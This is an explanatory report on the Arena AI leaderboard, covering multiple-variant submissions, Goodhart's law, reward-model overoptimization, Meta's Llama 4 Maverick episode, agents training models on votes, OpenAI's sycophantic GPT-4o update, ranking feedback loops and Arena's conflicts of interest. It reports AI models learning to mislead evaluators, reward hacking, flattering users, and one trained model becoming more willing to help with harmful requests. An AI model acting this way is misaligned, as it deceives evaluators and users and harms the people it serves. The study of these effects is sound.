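A ban on withdrawing scores would make selection visible, but it wouldn't end the advantage of submitting many versions. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a case with no private testing, where every submitted model appears on the public leaderboard. They proved that a company with a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first can still gain by submitting the same model more than once. In simulations based on Arena's data, adding one or a few copies substantially raised some models' rankings.

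Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, because each copy gets its own random set of votes and the company needs only one of them to do well. A copy also changes the competition for other models, but Hays and colleagues show that this effect is small when each pair of models has many votes.

They propose asking each company to rank its own models in advance. If two of the models then score in the opposite order, both receive the lower score. Suppose Cohere had ranked the first of its identical copies above the second. If the first scored 1069 and the second 1052, the first would keep its 1069. If the scores were reversed, both would get 1052. Either way, Cohere's best score would be the first copy's own score, so the second copy would bring no benefit.

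The method could also make the ranking more accurate, because companies often know which of their models is better. But a lab that is using Arena to find out which of its variants people prefer might guess wrong, and the better variant would then be marked down to the level of the worse one. The lab could avoid this by testing privately first and submitting only the winner, so the method would work only if Arena also restricted private testing or excluded votes from it.

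Even an honest count of variants isn't always enough to estimate how much private testing raised a score. Yang and Chen's calculation assumes that a lab fixes its list of candidates before seeing any results, and they recommend that leaderboards ask for a record of this as well as the number. If a lab tests five variants, studies the votes and then builds five more to suit them, the later variants may score higher because the lab has learned what Arena's voters like. The calculation doesn't measure that gain, because it covers only luck.

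## What happens to models when labs train them to win votes?

A lab that has learned what Arena's voters like can train its next model to do more of it. The model's Arena score then rises whether the training made it better overall or only better at winning votes.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it "for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, quotes him and describes four ways this can happen, which Manheim and Garrabrant had set out a year earlier. On a leaderboard, the pattern is that models with higher scores tend to be more useful, and labs put pressure on that pattern by competing for high scores.

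In regressional Goodhart, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing the highest scorer also selects for whatever else raised its score. If a lab tests 27 identical copies of a model and publishes the one with the highest score, it selects only for luck. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to handle, because people can estimate how much of a top score is error and discount it.

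In extremal Goodhart, someone pushes the measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Suppose the answers on Arena run from 50 to 500 words, and the longer ones are usually more helpful. A lab that trains its model to write more might end up with 3,000-word answers, which take over ten minutes to read. The old votes can't show whether these answers are helpful, because voters had never seen any that long.

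Causal Goodhart can happen within the old range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that informative answers tend to be longer. Making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative, so a lab that trains for length gets longer answers without improving their quality.

Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate gaming of a measure. A lab could organise votes for its model, or submit one version to the leaderboard and sell another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term for a model that manipulates the measure, and considers the models in its experiments too weak to do that. The small models in Wen and colleagues' experiments nevertheless learned to mislead their evaluators through ordinary training, presumably without planning to.

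Goodhart's law doesn't always mean that chasing a measure does harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a very simple case, in which

score = quality + error

If the errors follow a bell curve, a high score becomes a less reliable sign of quality, but higher-scoring models are still better on average. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, the highest-scoring models can be worse than those just below them. This could happen on a leaderboard if most habits moved a score by a few points, but one rare trick that did nothing for users raised it by 200.

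### When more training backfires

In RLHF, a language model trains against a reward model, which predicts people's judgments. Because the reward model is only a proxy for those judgments, Goodhart's law applies to it too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the effect by replacing human judges with a fixed AI model that could score any answer, and treated its scores as the "true" reward. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the true reward first rose and then fell.

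Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far training can usefully go with a given amount of data. In a simplified model, they proved that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data, K is how far training may move the model from its starting point (technically, a KL divergence), p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, and σ is how much answers vary in true reward. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise the limit and may start to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The logarithm grows so slowly that going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only about doubles the useful value of K.

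Aouad and colleagues then tested this on prompts from Arena. A 70-billion-parameter model judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models learned to predict its judgments. Each smaller model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. For the smallest model, the largest gain in true reward grew almost exactly in line with the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

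In both of these studies, the "true" reward came from the same judge that supplied the training data. On Arena, that judge would be the voters, so the results describe how a lab can overdo its training and fail even to please voters. Fresh votes help with that problem, although they help less with each round, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). But they don't help with errors that voters overlook, because even a reward model that predicted every vote perfectly would not penalize those errors.

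### How battle data reaches labs

A lab that runs its own model can collect every prompt the model receives on Arena, but it doesn't automatically learn how people voted. In its March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024) offered labs early access, on request, to battles that included their own model's answers, though it might hide the opponent's name. It said it would periodically release 20% of the votes to the public.

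The public's access to votes has improved since then. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but only some of the prompts and answers. A later version of the policy gave labs that test unreleased models those models' scores and a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

A lab with more models in more battles therefore gets more data. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of all the data from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI received about 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Private variants add to a lab's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the figure for the prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

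LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the platform, not the 8.8% it read in the study. The two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open, since the study's open-weight and open-source shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

These shares show what labs could have used, but they don't prove that any lab trained on the data. Singh and colleagues think some probably did, because a high rank is so valuable. They add that a lab can benefit without training on the prompts directly, for example by using them to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in its other training data. LMArena cites its steady supply of new prompts as a safeguard. This prevents models from memorising most of the answers, but a model can learn what kind of answer voters like without having seen the exact question.

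### An experiment with Arena data

To test how useful Arena data is for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere base model with seven billion parameters. They trained each copy for the same number of steps and varied only the mix of examples. The examples came from Arena battles and from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

They then tested the copies on Arena-Hard, using 500 difficult English prompts from Arena. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

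| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied that the result is not reliable evidence about its leaderboard, because an AI judge, not human voters, scored the answers to a fixed set of 500 prompts.

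LMArena is right that we can't convert the result into places on the leaderboard. If GPT-4o's verdicts were votes, the gain would be about 200 points, but Kargi and Salinas found that AI judges exaggerate the gaps between models. Singh and colleagues defend Arena-Hard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. That figure comes from many models of very different quality, and it needn't hold for a model just trained on Arena data, because Goodhart's law applies to Arena-Hard too.

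The 26-point gain is still too large to be chance, since the margin of error with 500 prompts is about four percentage points. After training on Arena data, GPT-4o chose the model's answers to Arena-style prompts much more often, even though Singh and colleagues hadn't tuned the training to get the most out of the data. Most of the gain had appeared by the time Arena data made up 30% of the training mix.

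It is harder to say whether the model improved in general. Singh and colleagues take the MMLU scores as a sign that the gain is specific to Arena. But the copy with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points, less than the copy with 30% Arena data, and chat examples are unlikely to teach a model much for a multiple-choice exam. A more informative test would use the same judge on open-ended questions from another source, such as a company's help desk. A similar gain there would suggest that Arena battles are good training material in general.

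### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned for the leaderboard began on 5 April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's launch post, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta sent the leaderboard a different version of the model from the one people could download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that AI researchers found in the fine print that the leaderboard version was "optimized for conversationality." Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who had been impressed by the model's second place, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that earned it.

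LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In them, the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With style control on, the model fell from second place to fifth. *Llama 4* (2025), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, called the experimental version's character "juvenile" but described the downloadable model as quite smart, with a reasonable tone.

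LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also promised to update its rules and test the downloadable version. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that it was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

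As The Decoder pointed out, many models' scores were very close together, so the fall of 30 places was less serious than it sounds. The downloadable version, which was not the model behind the leaderboard result in Meta's launch post, also did fairly well on other tests. On the capability index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, it ranked 15th of 101 models at its release.

Meta said that it experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the chat version was one of these. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test questions, and attributed the uneven quality people noticed to early technical problems at the services running the model. LMArena's rules at the time didn't explicitly prohibit what Meta did, according to The Verge. Arena now requires labs that test a model before its general release to confirm that the two versions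 are identical. This addresses the problem of testing one version and releasing another, but a lab can still tune its released model to win votes.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun's account supports what the fine print had already shown about Arena and suggests that the problem went beyond one leaderboard. His account isn't evidence that Meta trained on test questions. He had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known the details firsthand.

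The case shows how much a company can gain with voters by tuning a model for chat, but not how the tuning affected the model's skill at mathematics or code, because Meta didn't release the experimental version for others to test. Interconnects says that many open models have done well on the leaderboard while losing those skills, but it names none of them and gives no figures.

### The case for training on preferences

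LMArena has argued that when its data helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing!" This argument has a lot of merit, because a base model is trained to predict text and needs further training to become a good assistant. The base model that the agents in *RSI Arena* started from, for example, hadn't learned when to stop writing.

Human judgments are a natural guide for that training. Someone who votes against an answer that breaks off halfway, or that refuses a harmless request, has found a real fault. A tone that people prefer is part of what makes the letter to the landlord good. Companies in every industry change their products to suit their customers, and we don't usually call that cheating.

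Voters can prefer qualities that matter little outside the Arena, so a higher Arena score doesn't by itself show that a model has become more useful.

### Ten models trained on their own votes

*RSI Arena* provides the most direct recent evidence. Ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, spent six days turning the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. People then compared the assistants in blind battles. Each agent received the 213 to 276 battles involving its own assistant, including the votes, and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting. NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, took part unchanged in both rounds as a reference.

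Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's version after style control, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Progress on benchmarks was much smaller, with a median change of +2 on a scale where 0 is the base model and 100 is NVIDIA's version. The table shows four of the models.

| Agent | Change in rating relative to NVIDIA's version | Change in benchmark progress | Median answer length |
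|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | From 61 to 508 tokens |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | From 326 to 322 tokens |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 | Longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | From 519 to 305 tokens |

The DeepSeek agent's model probably became more useful. In the first round, a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters, which is too short for many questions. It also gave less help with harmful requests after the second round of training, and its benchmark results didn't get worse.

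The MiniMax agent's model is a more worrying case. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program looks for, compared with 80 before. Much of the drop in its benchmark score therefore came from not following the format rather than from lost knowledge. Someone chatting with the model might never notice the missing line, but it would matter to a company whose software reads it. The model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. On a test of this, where a lower score is safer, its score rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

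The agents worked out for themselves what voters liked. Some responded to real faults, such as incomplete answers, repetition and unnecessary refusals. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's instructions and training examples to encourage longer answers. Another relied on a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length alone did. No agent showed any sign of trying to persuade voters or interfere with the voting.

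The correlation between benchmark progress and the style-controlled rating fell from 0.72 before the agents trained on votes to 0.30 afterwards. Goodhart's law would predict this fall, but with only ten models it could easily be chance. The second round also had different questions, and the agents had three extra days of training as well as the votes. To isolate the effect of the votes, the researchers would need a second group of agents with the same extra time but no votes, and several runs of each group.

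### Telling improvement from overfitting

Votes alone can't distinguish a better model from one that has overfitted to the leaderboard, meaning it has learned what wins there but not elsewhere. To check for overfitting, a lab could save a copy of its model after each round of training on votes and have experts check the copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

| Copy | Win rate against the original | Answers that experts judge correct |
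|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 80% |
| After round 1 | 56% | 84% |
| After round 2 | 60% | 84% |
| After round 3 | 63% | 79% |

Round 1 made the model more popular and more accurate. Round 2 made it more popular but no more accurate, which may still be worth having if the answers became clearer or more pleasant to read. Round 3 made it less accurate than the original, so the lab should go back to an earlier copy, even though a lab that looked only at votes would keep training.

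Besides checking correctness, a lab can test what caused a gain in votes and whether the new version helps its customers. If the gain disappears when other people vote on prompts from their own work, the model has probably adapted to Arena's visitors. If it disappears when both answers have the same layout, the lab has mostly improved the formatting. If customers randomly assigned the new version finish more of their tasks than those who keep the old one, the improvement is real for them, whatever caused it.

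There is little public evidence of this kind about the leading models. In Arena's fact-checks, most companies' models had become more popular with voters without becoming steadily more factual. This could be because labs trained for votes and neglected accuracy, or because newer models had improved mainly at other things, such as writing or planning. The labs could find out which it was, because they can save and test copies of a model from every stage of training, while outsiders usually see only the version a lab releases.

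## How does the leaderboard's influence on releases change what it measures?

A lab can test several candidate models on Arena under code names, release one partly because of visitors' votes, and advertise its rank. If customers and investors respond, the lab has a reason to do the same with its next model. Arena then ranks models that its earlier rankings helped to shape.

### How much of this loop is documented?

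Companies test models on Arena before releasing them. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the name "summit" before its August 2025 release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Google tested an image model there as "Nano Banana" and later used the nickname for the product. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests and evaluated about 400 public models.

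It is harder to show that votes decided which candidate a lab released. Arena tells visitors that their votes can do this, but labs also consider their own tests, costs and safety results, and rarely explain how they weighed them. OpenAI collected votes on "summit", but we don't know what it would have done if the votes had been bad. The test didn't secure a lasting first place either, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5 three weeks after GPT-5's release, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025).

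Labs advertise their ranks. Meta did so with Llama 4, and Google did so when it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, citing the model's first place and its score of 1501. Any claim that labs also time their launches by rank is an inference. Private testing lets a lab learn a candidate model's score before it announces a launch date, but that doesn't show that any lab has moved a launch because of a score.

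Sadeghi and colleagues' interviews with eight researchers offer a little evidence about how users respond. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. The three who worked on language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best current models. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

The study's tallies don't fully support its conclusion that all eight participants used leaderboards despite distrusting them, since only three described using one to narrow down their options. The interviewers also showed everyone examples of both kinds of leaderboard, so the unanimous preference for human votes may partly be a first impression. Rankings could still influence people indirectly, through the colleagues who advise them.

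### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most detailed public account of a lab letting users' approval decide a release is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The preference signals OpenAI described came from its own ChatGPT users, not from Arena votes.

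Those signals first influenced the update during training, when OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that specifically measured sycophancy. It launched the model because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

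The user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault that the ratings had encouraged, because the trial and the ratings both measured whether people liked the answers. A lab that trains on Arena votes and then uses Arena votes to pick a candidate model has the same problem. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, but a comment that a model seems "slightly off" is easy to overrule when the measured results are good.

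OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if its measurements looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI kept using user feedback, which is reasonable because a thumbs-down often points to a real fault.

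### What rankings did to law schools

People often change their behaviour because someone is measuring it, which social scientists call reactivity. Espeland and Sauder studied this in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) by interviewing people at American law schools about the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking.

They describe two main ways the ranking changed the schools. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Applicants treated small differences in rank as meaningful, so a school that moved up attracted students with better test scores, which helped its next rank. The ranking also relied on a survey of schools' reputations, and people who knew little about a school could base their answers on its previous rank.

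The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. Once every school had a single number, a school that specialised in serving local students looked like a worse version of a famous one. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some put students with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking didn't count at the time, or temporarily hired their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

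Arena's blind voting avoids the problem with the reputation survey, but the other effects are still possible. A high rank could bring a lab more customers, and thus more money and data to train a better model. The ranking would then have helped the lab gain a real lead.

Competing for a single score can also make labs' assistants more alike. Suppose one lab wants its assistant to give brief answers and another wants its assistant to teach. If both train their assistants to win the same votes, a user who prefers brief answers may lose a good option. The ranking won't show this loss because it covers only models that exist.

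### A ranking that helps make itself true

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt developed a mathematical theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if publishing it or acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A simple version for two models, A and B, is

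A's next lead = d + k × A's published lead

where d is the lead A would have if nobody published a ranking, and k is how strongly the published lead feeds back into later votes. Suppose d is 10 points and k is 0.3. If Arena first publishes a lead of 10, the next measurement gives 13, then 13.9, then about 14.2. The lead settles at

d / (1 − k) = 10 / 0.7, or about 14.3 points

Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of resting point performatively stable, because the prediction fits the data that arise after people respond to it. They prove that repeatedly updating a prediction leads to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the prediction. In this example, k must be between −1 and 1.

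Once A's lead reaches 14.3 points, new votes will keep confirming it, even though 4.3 of those points exist only because of the ranking. Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, but it can't reveal this kind of feedback.

The feedback can also reduce a lead. If B's makers respond to A's success by copying A's style, k might be −0.3, and the lead would settle at about 7.7 points. We don't know how large k is on Arena, or even whether it is usually positive. We also can't treat the whole effect as an error, because some of it may come from labs improving their models.

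### Why selected models make the score less informative

The loop also affects what a score says about other qualities. Suppose labs have built 100 candidate models, and popularity with voters tends to go with skill at coding:

| | Good at coding | Poor at coding |
|---|---|---|
| Popular with voters | 35 | 15 |
| Unpopular with voters | 15 | 35 |

Among all the candidate models, 70% of the popular ones are good at coding, compared with 30% of the unpopular ones. If labs release every model except the 35 that are neither popular nor good at coding, then 70% of the popular models released are good at coding, as are all 15 of the unpopular ones. A buyer who chose a popular model for its coding skill would then do worse than one who chose an unpopular model.

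Real labs are less strict than this, so the relationship would usually weaken rather than reverse. Suppose appeal to voters has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy among candidates, and each lab releases the most appealing of ten. If both qualities follow a bell curve and every lab's candidates have the same average and spread, the correlation among released models is

r × √v / √(1 − r² + r² × v)

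where r is the original correlation and v is the variance of the best of ten draws, about 0.34 if a single draw has a variance of 1. The correlation falls from 0.5 to about 0.32. It would fall less if some labs built much better models than others, because those differences would remain after the selection.

Customers can still benefit from this selection because appeal and accuracy are correlated. The released models would be 0.77 standard deviations more accurate than the average candidate, though choosing directly for accuracy would have gained twice as much, 1.54. But selecting by votes also makes the published scores a weaker guide to which lab's model is more accurate.

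The relationship between Arena scores and other qualities changes again when labs check for those qualities before releasing a model. If every lab rejected candidates below a high standard of accuracy, the Arena score would be a weaker indicator of accuracy, but buyers would have less reason to worry about accuracy.

### Voters who get used to a style

The models that labs release may also change what voters like. People could get used to a style, just as Arena's newcomers became harder to please over time. If most assistants give long, cheerful answers with headings, a short plain answer may start to seem lazy.

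There is only indirect evidence that familiarity affects votes. Voters' bias towards the company that had answered earlier in a conversation may be a sign of it, but that bias arose within a single conversation. Familiarity could also make a style less popular, since people may get tired of emojis.

Arena could test this by taking pairs of unchanged models and estimating the effects of length and formatting on votes separately for each month. If similar voters with similar prompts chose the longer of the same two models' answers more often over time, their tastes would probably have changed. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model's share of wins was steady in 2024, which is somewhat reassuring, but opposite trends for particular styles could have canceled out.

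### Labs that skip the testing

A lab that doesn't test privately is at a disadvantage even if its models are just as good. In the earlier example with moderately different candidates, the best of 27 had a lasting 38-point advantage over the average candidate, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place on the text board. A low rank may therefore mean that a lab builds worse models, that it chose its candidate by some other standard, or that it had only one candidate.

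Arena lets the company behind a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation starts. A lab could use this prompt to make the model answer at the length and in the tone that Arena's voters like. A customer who builds a product on the same model with different instructions may get answers in quite a different style.

A lab can decline to prepare for the leaderboard, but it can't easily avoid being ranked. Arena's rules allow it to list models with public weights or a public API, whether or not the company wants them included.

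### Who pays Arena?

Arena sells evaluations to some of the labs it ranks. It introduced its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. According to SiliconANGLE, labs and other companies pay for detailed results from Arena's users and receive samples of the underlying feedback so they can check the numbers. The Information names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers.

The service's annualised revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, reached $30 million by about the end of 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, infers from the fast growth that most of the early revenue came from a few large customers.

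If that is right, Arena would have a lot to lose if a big lab left. It could be tempted to favor customers in ways readers wouldn't notice, such as giving their models more battles or being slow to adopt a rule they dislike. But labs pay for Arena's results partly because other people trust those results, which gives Arena a strong reason not to sell places in the ranking.

A more likely problem is that Arena earns more when labs test more. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit on the number of private variants, which could reduce Arena's revenue if labs pay to test them. Revenue can't have been the only reason Arena refused, since it was already defending private testing several months before it launched the paid service. But it now has more financial reason to refuse than it did then.

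Other leaderboards face the same conflict. Labs also pay Design Arena, which ranks models for design work, for private evaluations and launch-day tests. Sacra estimates that Design Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $60 million in July 2026.

Two of Arena's investors also back labs that it ranks. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led Arena's $200 million funding round in October 2026, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed also led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI. The two firms' interests therefore partly conflict, and an investment in a lab isn't evidence that a firm has tried to influence the lab's score.

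### Betting on first place

Some people have a more direct stake in the ranking because they bet on it. On the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Both markets offer monthly contracts on the best AI model and use Arena's text ranking, with style control removed, to decide which contracts pay out. Polymarket's contracts are on companies, and Kalshi's are on individual models.

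According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), Polymarket's monthly contracts had a total trading volume of about $202 million from August 2025 to October 2026. Monthly volume peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and fell to $4 million by October 2026. Kalshi's total was about $12 million. Traders can buy and sell the same contract several times, so the amount anyone could win or lose was smaller than these totals.

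These contracts make small differences on the leaderboard worth money. On 24 November, DeFi Rate listed Gemini 4 Carbon 11 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon had about 4,300 votes two days earlier, so reversing roughly 70 of its wins would have erased a lead of that size. This would have affected Kalshi's contracts on the two models but not Polymarket's contract on Google, because Google makes both models. A manipulator would have to recognise the models and get past Arena's filters, and we don't know whether anyone has tried.

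Inside information is another risk, because people at Arena and at the labs can know how an unreleased model is doing before the public does. The rules for one contract, Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?*, bar employees of the organisation whose data decides the outcome from trading, along with anyone who has important non-public information. According to Semafor, OpenAI has banned its staff from using confidential information on prediction markets and fired a worker who broke the rule, though Semafor doesn't say that the worker bet on Arena's ranking. Semafor also contacted more than 100 companies and found that few had explicit rules.

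A Kalshi spokesperson told PYMNTS that its markets serve as "a source of truth" on AI progress and other topics. That is misleading for these contracts, because their odds reflect where traders expect Arena's ranking to stand on a certain day. A journalist who cites the odds alongside the ranking is therefore not adding independent evidence about which model is best.

### What outsiders can check

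Angelopoulos describes Arena as "free and independent". *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) reports that the company argued, when it announced its October funding, that fixed tests stop working once models adapt to them and that the industry needs a neutral third party. But models can adapt to voters' tastes too, and neutrality is hard to judge without access to the company's records.

Arena does have several useful safeguards. Its rule against stopping the test of a public model makes no exception for paying customers. It also logs changes to its methods. Its rules state that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data", which is true of only part of the process:

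| Question | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Does the ranking method work as described? | They can read the code and run it on the data Arena releases |
| Did Arena remove the right votes? | Very little, because Arena filters the votes before releasing them |
| How many private variants did a lab test? | Only what the lab or Arena chooses to reveal |
| Do customers' models get more battles? | They can look for signs in the released data, but Arena doesn't promise to publish its sampling rates |
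| How much does each lab pay? | Only what the companies disclose or reporters find out |

Four of the researchers interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues asked for information about who the voters are, and one raised conflicts of interest in how organisations run leaderboards. Since February 2026, Arena has funded independent academic research on evaluation. This could improve its methods, but researchers who depend on Arena's money may find it awkward to investigate the company.

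An outside auditor with access to the raw votes and customer records could check whether the filters remove votes against customers' models more often than votes against other labs' models, and whether customers' models get more battles after accounting for age and rank. Arena could publish the results without revealing anyone's prompts or unreleased products.
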